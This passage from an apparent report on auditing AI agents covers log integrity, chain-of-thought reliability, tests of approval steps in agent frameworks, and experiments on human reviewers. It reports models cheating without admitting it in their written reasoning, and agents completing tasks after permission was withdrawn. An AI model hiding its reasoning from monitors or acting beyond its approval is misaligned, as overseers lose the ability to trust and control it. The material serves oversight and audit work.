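In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software around a coding agent omit or invent a log entry in 28 runs. The log's own hash chain exposed none of these changes, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

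Nian and colleagues grade logs on a four-step scale: no protection, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. A log can reach the top of this scale even if it omits half of what the agent did. The phrase "tamper-proof logs", which buyers may see in sales material, therefore refers only to integrity.

Protecting a log's integrity is still worthwhile, especially for approvals that people may later want to rewrite. Ojewale and colleagues propose a hash-chained ledger that records approvals, and waivers of the usual rules, alongside technical events. Nian and colleagues point out that these events are stages in the model's life cycle, such as the start of further training or the completion of a deployment, and don't include the tool calls an agent makes while running. A lender could use such a ledger, with outside checkpoints, to show that nobody had rewritten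 the risk committee's approval of the scoring model, but it would need another record to show which letters went out.

### Do the assumptions hold?

For the proofs, Zhao assumes that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their log, but never record an action that didn't happen. Zhao also assumes that independent writers keep honest, accurate records that the agent's team can't alter. A "supported" verdict also requires a route that every relevant action must take, such as the mail gateway.

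**Honest independent writers.** In the email case, the same firm owns the agent, the authorization server and the gateway. Its identity team and IT department export the server and gateway logs, which makes those logs independent enough for an internal auditor who is checking the agent's team. An insurer in a dispute with the whole firm could reasonably treat all three logs as the firm's own, leaving no independent record. The insurer would want outside evidence, such as the recipient's copy of the email or an outside mail provider's records.

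Even an honest log writer can accurately record a false message. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues changed the output of a failing software test to say that it had passed, before either the AI model or the agent's log received it. The outside log of messages to the model therefore contained the false result too. A separate log of the computer's processes showed the failure in all 11 runs in which there was a failing result to alter, because it had recorded the code that the test program returned when it failed. An independent record is more useful when it captures the effect of an action rather than a message about it.

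Zhao also assumes that an approval under a signed-in account came from the account's owner, which fails when underwriters share a login.

The assumption that a log contains no invented actions is fairly safe for prohibitions. An agent's team has little reason to invent a forbidden email, although faulty software might record one by mistake. For the email to the press address, the gateway's record proves that a delivery took place, but the auditor relies on the agent's own entry to show that the agent sent it. The assumption is riskier when the claim is that someone did what they were required to do. A lender that says its underwriters opened the payslips for every refusal has an obvious reason to invent those entries. The evidence for that claim has to come from a system the lending team can't write to, such as the document store's access log.

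**The gateway must be impossible to bypass.** The mail gateway handles only mail, so an agent with a web browser might bypass it by uploading a document to a file-sharing site or using a personal email account. Dai and colleagues closed such routes in 84 of their runs by confining the agent to a network whose only exit was the logging system, and no outside connection succeeded. Closing these routes is much harder on a company's ordinary network, particularly if staff can give agents new tools. The firm could limit its claim to emails that pass through the gateway, which is easier to prove but wouldn't reassure a client whose document leaked by another route.

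Even if all these assumptions hold, auditors cannot tell from a log whether some policies were followed. For example, whether an email breaks a rule against disclosing identifying information depends on what the text means, which no log field records. Zhao has not yet tested the method on real audits, so nobody knows how often auditors using it would reach the right verdict or how long they would take.

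### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This text seems to explain why the agent acted, but the audited system writes it, and no outsider can observe the process it describes. Unlike a mail gateway, which can confirm that an email went out, the model provider's copy of a chain of thought can confirm only that the model produced those words.

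The FSB's June consultation was inconsistent about reasoning logs, as AIUC pointed out in its response. It suggested that firms log an agent's reasoning at each decision point, and it listed chain-of-thought logs as enhanced documentation for generative AI. But one of its annexes said that the reasoning a model displays may not reflect the steps it took.

AIUC asked the FSB to resolve this by encouraging firms to rely instead on records of what the agent did in each run. It warned that word-for-word reasoning can give false assurance, and that storing it may expose private data, trade secrets or legally privileged material. In *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation*, Devin, an individual respondent, made the milder request that firms corroborate reasoning traces with evidence about the decision itself.

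Experiments support the annex. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In one version, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Claude disclosed using that hint 41% of the time, and R1 19%. An auditor who relied on the reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

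Those models date from early 2025, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. The models could also use the hints easily without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR made the hints hard enough that models had to work through them in writing, and the reasoning then almost always showed that the model had used the hint. Written reasoning is therefore probably better evidence about a long calculation than about a simple influence. For example, a model could mark down an applicant because of a postcode without mentioning it in writing.

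Reasoning can also contain admissions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found that a second model caught more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and results. But when they trained the first model to avoid incriminating thoughts, it sometimes kept cheating without mentioning it. An investigator who finds "the user said not to send this, but I will" therefore has an excellent lead, but learns much less from finding nothing suspicious.

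Readers of agent records also tend to overestimate how much of the evidence is independent of the agent. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to examine records of agents' runs, cite their evidence, and identify which of it rested on something other than the agent's own words. The models overestimated the share of such evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points.

A firm that keeps records of an agent's reasoning should check them against other logs. If an agent writes that it compared the applicant's income with the payslip, the document store's log should show that it opened the payslip first. If the log shows no access, the investigator should not rely on the agent's statement. A logged access shows that the agent retrieved the payslip, but not whether the income figure affected the recommendation.

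## Tests of whether approval steps control software

Logs are evidence of what happened in past runs. To find out whether an approval step controls an AI agent, an outsider can also ask for a test in which someone refuses an action and checks whether it happens anyway. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on three language models, several agent frameworks and 100 public workflows. An agent framework is ready-made software for building agents. It schedules their steps, pauses them for approval and resumes them afterwards.

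### One test for "no" and one for "yes"

A system passes the refusal safety test if it never carries out an action that a person has refused, not even one it later reverses. It passes the approval completion test, which the paper calls "bounded authorization completeness", if it finishes every approved action within a fixed number of turns, as long as the action is still possible and its conditions still hold. For example, if a manager approves cancelling one order but refuses to cancel another, the system must cancel only the first to pass both tests.

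A useless system can block every refused action or complete every approved one. A dummy program that never acted blocked all 100 refused actions but completed none of the 100 approved ones. Another that always acted completed all the approved actions, but it also carried out all 100 refused ones. A vendor's statement that no refused action has ever run therefore means little without the share of approved actions that were completed.

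The researchers ran each case twice from the same starting point, with the same proposed action, and changed only whether the person approved or refused it. If the action is cancelling a customer's order, the shop's database should list the order as cancelled after approval and stay unchanged after refusal. If the order is cancelled both times, the person's answer did not control the action.

The testers read the outcome from the database or a similar record, not from the agent's closing message, because an agent can write "I've cancelled your order" without cancelling it. When an approved action was missing from the record, they ran it on a copy of the system to confirm that it had been possible.

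| System tested | Approvals not completed | Refusals breached |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models, shop tasks | 7 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| CrewAI, resuming after a pause | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Google ADK, two approvals in one reply | One of the two actions, in every task | None reported |
| Public n8n workflows | None, because the study kept only workflows where approval worked | 4 of 59 |

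### The models obeyed refusals

The models worked as customer service agents in a simulated shop, with tools from τ-bench, a public benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100 of its approved cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97, and GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96. None of them carried out a refused action, but with no failures in 100 cases, each model's true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

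In one of the seven unfinished cases, GPT-6.1-Sol confused the customer's profile address with the address on an order. In another, it cancelled one order, then asked again about a second order that the person had already approved. In a third, it found that an exchange would change the price and asked for confirmation. This was arguably right, since nobody had agreed to the new price, so seven slightly overstates the number of errors. In 3,300 further runs, all with approval, the models left 68 unfinished, or about 2%.

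Deng and colleagues also tested the models under pressure, for instance by making a shipment urgent or leaving an older, broader consent in the conversation. The models complied with all 72 refusals in these cases and still finished the work the person had allowed.

### Approvals that frameworks lost

CrewAI, a popular framework, did worse. The researchers paused processes that had several branches, gave approval, and let the software resume. Version 1.15.37 still had the approval, the business records and the results of the finished branch, but it had lost the entry showing that the approved branch was waiting to run, so it never carried out 336 of 672 approved actions. A repaired copy completed all 672.

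The 50% failure rate probably reflects the arrangements the researchers chose, because they ran the same 42 proposals through many variations. It isn't an estimate for CrewAI's users. But an auditor who checked only the approvals would have found 672 of them in good order. To discover the missing actions, the auditor would have had to check the effects.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lost approvals in a different way. In three tasks, an agent proposed two cancellations and the person approved both. When both answers arrived in a single reply, only one cancellation went ahead, in every task and with every model, but both went ahead when the answers arrived separately. The researchers also ran saved proposals through the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangGraph and found no such losses, so these faults belong to particular designs and not to agent frameworks in general.

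Losing an approved action is easy to miss because nothing crashes. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) examined 5,669 bug reports from five frameworks, including CrewAI and LangGraph. It classed 76% of the reports as incorrect functionality and recommended testing for more than crashes. A framework's own record may not show the loss either. CrewAI's changelog for an earlier version lists a fix to "record task failures as failures, not successes".

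CrewAI released the tested version on 7 November 2026. Releasebot's *CrewAI Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the vendor's notes, lists a related fix from 12 November that keeps the outputs of earlier steps when a process resumes after human feedback. None of the notes up to 24 November describes a fix for an approved step that never runs, but the notes are brief and could omit one.

### Four workflows that acted after "Reject"

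On n8n, an automation platform, users build workflows by connecting steps in a diagram, and many publish theirs for others to copy. Deng and colleagues picked 100 public workflows whose approval paths they could interpret. Thirty-three did not run to the end, two failed the check that approval led to the action, and six were not comparable. After "Reject", the protected action did not happen in 55 of the remaining 59 workflows but still happened in the other four.

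That is 6.8%, with a 95% interval of 2.7% to 16.2%. The interval accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, and this sample was not random.

Three of the four workflows never checked the person's answer. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post, whichever button the person pressed. In the fourth, "Reject" led to the correct branch, but a step there set the status field to "Approved". This fault is the most troubling for an auditor because the workflow would record approval of something a person had refused. Changing the status to "Pending" fixed it.

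All four workflows passed a check that an approval step was present. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of this check, both of which software can run on a workflow diagram without running the workflow. The simple version looks for a human step anywhere in the diagram. The stricter version removes every human step and looks for a route from the start to a sensitive action. If a route remains, the agent can reach that action without asking anyone.

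A workflow with four steps in a row (start, draft a post, ask a person, publish) passes even the stricter version of the test, because the checking software finds no route to "publish" once it removes "ask a person". But only one arrow leaves "ask a person", so the workflow publishes the post whether the person says yes or no.

Checks like these are good at finding missing steps. Ten of the 18 sample workflows that Xavier and colleagues built broke a rule requiring a human step. The checking software takes less than a second, even on large diagrams. The checks therefore give strong evidence of a problem when a workflow fails, but only weak evidence that the approval step controls the software when it passes.

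According to Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, a developer can add a yes-or-no confirmation by setting one parameter to "true". A reviewer who saw that setting in a configuration file would learn that the agent asks for confirmation, but not that ADK could drop one of two approvals. Google labels the feature experimental.

Many workflows have no approval step to test. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 public n8n workflows that use language models and found a human approval step between the model and an outside action in only 167, or 2.78%. In 4,101 others, the model's output could reach an outside service, such as email, without approval. They counted a workflow among the 167 if at least one of its paths had an approval step, so some of these may also have paths without one. Tang and colleagues caution that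 workflow files show how a workflow is designed, not what happens when it runs.

### Approvals that outlast the facts

A genuine approval can also go out of date before the software acts on it. Deng and colleagues tested this with simulated banking tasks on another framework, Agno. A person approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then reduced the balance, so the transfer would breach the reserve. The transfer still ran in all four such cases with each of the three models.

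In a second version, the person withdrew the first transfer and approved a different one. The first transfer still ran in all four cases, because Agno acted on the stored confirmation, which nothing had cancelled, before it processed the new message. For two of the models, the researchers had to adapt their procedure to reach the approval stage, so these results are less uniform than those of the shop tests.

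Agno had already fixed one fault in how it stores approvals. In August, it announced in *HITL confirmations propagate to tool execution on deserialization* (2026) that an approval would now stay attached to the right action after the software saved and reloaded it, but this attachment doesn't show whether the approval is still valid.

Independent work supports the finding. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about faults that vendors had fixed in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments it hadn't displayed. In the other five, the approval still applied after a relevant change. For example, a person approved running a script, somebody rewrote the script, and the product ran the new version. Because these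 faults were in products that people use, they complement laboratory tests. Santos-Grueiro also found that the approval tools in LangChain and OpenHands, two other agent frameworks, do not recheck the approval policy when the action runs.

Santos-Grueiro then withdrew approval, or changed a fact it depended on, while five models were working on tasks. When nobody told the models, they completed the task without authority in 69% to 94% of runs. When told of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol acted without authority in one of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. Two smaller models still did so in 10 and 15 runs. The models in the shop tests, which had a perfect record on refusals, could also read the refusal. The stronger models in both studies nearly always respected a refusal they could see, so the more common weakness is in the software that should deliver or enforce it.

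Ordinary performance tests can miss actions taken without permission. On three τ-bench tasks, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the first change to a customer's account. Four of the models still made the change in every run. The benchmark gave them full marks because it compares only the final database with the expected one.

### Checking again at the moment of action

Even if software checks the approval again just before acting, an error can occur in the short gap between the check and the action. In one set of tests, Santos-Grueiro withdrew approval after the last check but before the change to a ticket. The change went through in every design that checked before acting. It failed only where the ticket service had to accept a single-use permission for that exact change as part of the same operation. Such a permission can remain valid after approval is withdrawn, so it has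 to expire quickly.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why a log cannot prove that an approval step controlled the software. An entry that "Alice approved" does not identify which item she approved, under which policy version, or which steps the approval covered. The paper also notes that the person who approved a software change used to hold the login that carried it out. With an AI agent, a person may approve the change while the agent holds the login, so the agent can act without the approval.

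In a design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a separate component holds the login. Before it acts, it compares the approval record with the exact item, the policy version and the steps that ran. It should stop the social media post after a "Reject" even if the workflow's author forgot to check the answer. The researchers tried the design on records of 271,035 past decisions in code review, translation and writing assistance. This showed that the design is feasible, but not that it works better than an approval system in use, because they did not compare the two.

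Stricter checks can also block good work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data file that an agent has permission to release. A routine audit note and a failed quality check both change the file's version number, but only the failed check makes release unsafe. A system that stops whenever the version changes would pass the test of refusal safety but fail approval completion, because it would block the release after the audit note. In a mortgage file, a corrected phone number shouldn't cancel an underwriter's acceptance, but a new payslip probably should.

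### Testing the record of the decision

Approval software can make the right decision but lose the record of it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested Oathpost, a product that decides whether each of an agent's actions may run and saves each decision before returning it. Shaw crashed, froze, disconnected and filled up parts of the system in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every decision Oathpost returned was in the log exactly once.

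For comparison, Shaw changed a database setting so that the database confirmed each entry before it was safely on disk. Crashes then lost seven decisions over five runs, but the log's hash chain still passed verification every time, as the altered logs did in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. A workflow diagram would not show this setting, and most reviewers would not understand it.

The complete log also contained 287 decisions that the agent never received and 4,548 that arrived after it had stopped waiting. An auditor therefore can't assume that an allowed action was carried out, as with CrewAI's 336 approvals without actions. Another setting determines what happens when the product gives no answer. By default, the action goes ahead and the software records the missing answer, so a firm that wants the action to stop has to change the setting. All of Shaw's measurements come from one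 laptop.

### Running the test on a real system

Nobody seems to have independently repeated the study by Deng and colleagues. They chose shop and banking tasks that were likely to expose faults, public workflows that they could interpret, and particular software versions. Although their paper opens with imagined military and spacecraft examples, they didn't test any institution's live system, and the rates they found can't be used to predict how often a bank's approval steps fail. But one working counterexample is enough to refute the assumption that an agent with an approval step must be under control.

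An insurer or a loan buyer could ask the mortgage lender to run similar tests on a copy of its own system. An underwriter would reject the model's recommendation to refuse a test application, and the tester would check that no refusal letter reached the mailing queue. The underwriter would then accept the same recommendation from the same starting point, and exactly one letter should appear. The tester could also accept two recommendations together, or upload a new payslip after accepting a recommendation but before the letter goes out. These tests would not show whether underwriters read real files before accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

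The lender would need to repeat the tests after software updates. CrewAI alone released at least seven versions in the 17 days after the one that lost the approvals.

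## Experiments on what a human approval shows

Even if the lender's software obeys every approval and refusal, an entry reading "accepted by J. Ortiz, 10:42" shows only that somebody using that account clicked a button. The entry would look the same whether Ortiz checked the payslips and agreed with the model, trusted the score without opening the file, or disliked the applicant's neighbourhood and welcomed a reason to refuse.

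Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, and selective adherence means following advice only when it suits one's prior view. To measure either, experimenters deliberately give people wrong or discriminatory advice and count how often they follow it. A lender can't get this count from its approval log alone, because nobody has marked which recommendations were wrong.

### Approving an agent's actions

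In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions that an AI agent proposed. Half the actions broke the user's instructions, often in a way the last step didn't reveal. For example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

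| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

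Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of organising it better is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from about 20 points fewer forbidden approvals to 4 points more. The volunteers were unpaid and the analysis was exploratory, but the results suggest that an approval means little unless the record also shows what was on the reviewer's screen.

These volunteers met a forbidden action every other time, which probably made them more suspicious than people are at work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which dangerous requests were rare. The company paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

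About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so these rates compare different people, and those who answered more requests may have been less careful from the start. Still, the pattern fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

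In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The planted commands are much better evidence of that, but Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so developers at work might catch more.

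Asking reviewers how sure they are may not reveal whether they missed a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in ways that caused no visible failure. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defects, and others saw evidence of them but misread it.

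### Doctors given wrong advice

Experienced professionals also sometimes follow bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians first answered questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

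In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the AI's answer, they kept the right one in 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so the errors that seemed well supported may have been harder to spot anyway. But if the same happens with mortgages, a log showing that an underwriter opened the cited document is only weak evidence that the underwriter would have caught a mistake.

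A warning about the particular case can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six invented patient cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. That group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of the group without the warning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show which of them helped.

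General training in AI does not seem to be enough to protect physicians from errors in AI advice. An earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some could consult error-free AI advice, and the others could consult advice with planted errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group chose to consult the advice, and that the physicians exposed to errors scored significantly lower. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

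Experience in the task offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A senior reviewer's approval is therefore better evidence than a trainee's, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

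### Advice that suits the reviewer

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between two applicants twelve times (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The applicants were real people who had earlier solved sums or played a lending game, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

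The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they favoured women over men. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory model they favoured men. The model's discrimination affected the results even though a person made the final choice.

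But even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They conclude that people overrode the fair model to favour applicants they preferred, and followed the generic model more often when its grades matched their preferences. Their statistics are less clear on this, since the professionals' own preferences influenced choices about equally with and without AI.

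A reviewer who often overrides the model may be exercising judgement or acting on prejudice. Most participants would have earned more by following either model every time.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had also found no general automation bias in three experiments published in 2023. Participants in the Netherlands assessed teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human.

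The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

In a 2022 review of 41 policies on government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people often cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. He warned that a human reviewer can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable, and proposed that agencies produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. The later experiments support this proposal because their results vary so much between tasks.

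### When reviewers caught the errors

Review worked well in a study of default judgments, which courts issue when the person being sued doesn't respond. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt cases against a list of legal requirements. Randomly chosen students also saw AI recommendations that quoted the relevant lines of the court file. They were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes.

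The benefit was largest when the students had to search many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. They could check such a recommendation by reading the quoted line, which is much easier than judging whether a medical article supports a diagnosis. An underwriter can check an extracted income against a payslip just as easily, provided the software shows both.

Doctors have done well too. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. They usually identified the fabrications, and cardiologists working with the AI made fewer errors overall. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 predictions that pathologists saw. Adopting an AI error made a pathologist's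 diagnosis less accurate in 12 observations, which is only 0.2% of the total but one for every ten wrong predictions.

Several things may explain why reviewers did better in these studies.

The law students had up to ten minutes per case, while research attorneys at the Los Angeles court average about four. In a random sample of more than 90 requests for default judgment, six had defects that should have prevented judgment, but the court had rejected none on the requirements that Worledge and colleagues audited. The court was not using this AI, so human review can fail even without machine advice. The students also had an explicit checklist, so their results can't be attributed to the extra time alone.

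The students could see the evidence behind each recommendation, and the volunteers who saw a full log approved fewer forbidden actions than those who saw a short description. But the physicians misled by a plausible source also had more information, so it matters whether reviewers can use the information to test the advice.

The students had 80 minutes of training on the exact task, with practice cases. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, more advanced training strongly protected against automation bias. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had so few residents.

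**Authority to refuse.** Participants in all these experiments could reject advice without annoying a manager or missing a target, so the results are weak evidence about reviewers who can't. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals put their employer's interests first and asked for clearer guidance on when to override AI. Without such guidance, an underwriter may hesitate to override the AI even with formal authority to do so.

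### What a 99% agreement rate leaves open

Suppose a model makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 300 are wrong, and reviewers override 100. They have agreed with the model 99% of the time. Each override can catch at most one error, so:

share of errors caught ≤ overrides ÷ errors = 100 ÷ 300 ≈ 33%

The reviewers missed at least 200 errors. If half the overrides replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong one, the reviewers caught 50 errors, or 17%, and introduced 50 new ones. Overriding 100 cases at random would have caught about three errors.

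The same agreement rate would be excellent if the model had made 100 errors and the reviewers had overridden all of them. An outsider can't interpret the rate without an estimate of how many errors the model made.

The lender could estimate the number of missed errors by having a second underwriter decide a random sample of accepted cases without seeing the model's recommendation or the first decision. If 200 errors remain among 9,900 accepted cases, a sample of 500 should contain about ten. Finding ten would suggest about 198 missed errors in all, but with sampling error the true number could be anywhere from about 95 to 360. The second underwriter can also be wrong.

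| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | That a reviewer had no time to read the file | An open file may be unread, and a better display saves time |
| Override rate | That reviewers sometimes refuse | It depends on how many errors there were, and overrides can be wrong |
| Planted errors caught | How often reviewers catch errors of a known kind | Reviewers may learn to recognise the plants |
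| Sound cases rejected | Whether reviewers catch errors by refusing everything | The tester has to be sure the cases are sound |
| Blind second review | How many real errors reviewers missed | It needs large samples and a reliable second reviewer |

Approval time is more useful for ruling out a review than for proving one. The volunteers who saw the consequence of an action took less time than those who read the plain log, but they approved no more forbidden actions. An average time can also hide approvals made in batches, as in the dispute over Cigna's 1.2-second average. A lender should record when an underwriter opened each document as well as how long the file stayed open.

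The most direct way to measure how often underwriters catch errors is to plant some. The lender could put invented applications into the queue, some with an income that doesn't match the payslip, and stop them before any letter goes out. If underwriters catch 40 of 50 such errors, their true catch rate for that kind of error is probably between 67% and 89%. Planted errors have to be about as rare as real ones, because underwriters who expect them look harder. Some should also be subtle, because an underwriter who catches an absurd income may still not notice that overtime is missing.

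Chanda and colleagues used a more detailed measure. They recorded each physician's answer before showing the AI's, then calculated how often physicians who were wrong adopted correct advice (64.3%) and how often physicians who were right resisted wrong advice (64.6%). In lending, an "accepted by" entry doesn't show whether the underwriter agreed with the score or deferred to it. A lender could tell the difference by asking underwriters to decide a sample of files before seeing the score.

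### Approving each case or approving limits in advance

The best reason to have a person approve each decision is that the person may notice something no rule anticipated, such as a low payslip that covers only half a month because the applicant changed jobs. The person can then prevent a wrongful refusal, whereas monitoring usually finds it after the applicant has received it. Some laws also give people a right to meaningful human involvement in certain decisions.

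Advocates of approving limits in advance argue that human attention is scarce. They propose that an organisation decide once, with care, what a system may do, then have software enforce the limits and people examine samples of the results. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but people do seem to engage more with a plan than with the many individual steps that follow.

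Automated enforcement also did much better than people in Anthropic's test. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. That is a small gain for the attention of more than a thousand people. However, the check still missed about one dangerous command in ten, and Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

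*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the most direct comparison, and its results were unfavorable to rules set in advance. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group set rules beforehand for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. For a third group, a model decided which actions needed a person's approval.

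People asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. People who set rules in advance blocked about 40%, and Yan's adjusted estimate of the gap is 20.1 percentage points. But the second group's rules mostly deferred the decision, because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered.

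In the third group, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to a person, but people approved 46% of them, which limits how much good filtering can help.

Yan's result is weaker evidence against advance limits than it appears. Late in recruitment, Yan assigned new participants only to the group with advance rules, so the groups may have differed from the start. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help, since nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. A consumer choosing four settings is also quite different from a risk committee setting a lending limit. The study does suggest that a rule to "ask a person" postpones the decision, so a lender shouldn't count it as a limit.

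Advance limits also depend on software recognising which actions they cover. When Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools into categories, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

None of these experiments compared per-case approval with enforced limits and outcome monitoring inside a working institution. The evidence favours limits for frequent, similar actions that software can classify reliably, such as capping a refund. It favours individual review where mistakes are serious and the reviewer has the time and evidence to find them. Mortgage refusals could suit individual review, but the lender would have to test its own underwriters with planted errors. If they caught only 8 of 50, blocking any refusal where the extracted income and the payslip disagree would help applicants more than adding another "accept" button.

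## What inquiries, inspections and surveys have found

Official inquiries and audits are better than experiments at showing what happens to an institution's records over ten years, because investigators can often demand documents and question witnesses. Experiments can measure how often reviewers miss planted errors, but they can't follow records for that long. Three of the best-documented failures concern Australian welfare debts, British post offices and unemployment benefits in Michigan. The software in these cases mostly followed fixed rules or kept accounts. Much of the missing evidence concerned who knew that a system was unlawful or unreliable, and whom they told.

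### Robodebt and the advice that stayed in one department

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a debt recovery scheme known as Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". The department took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

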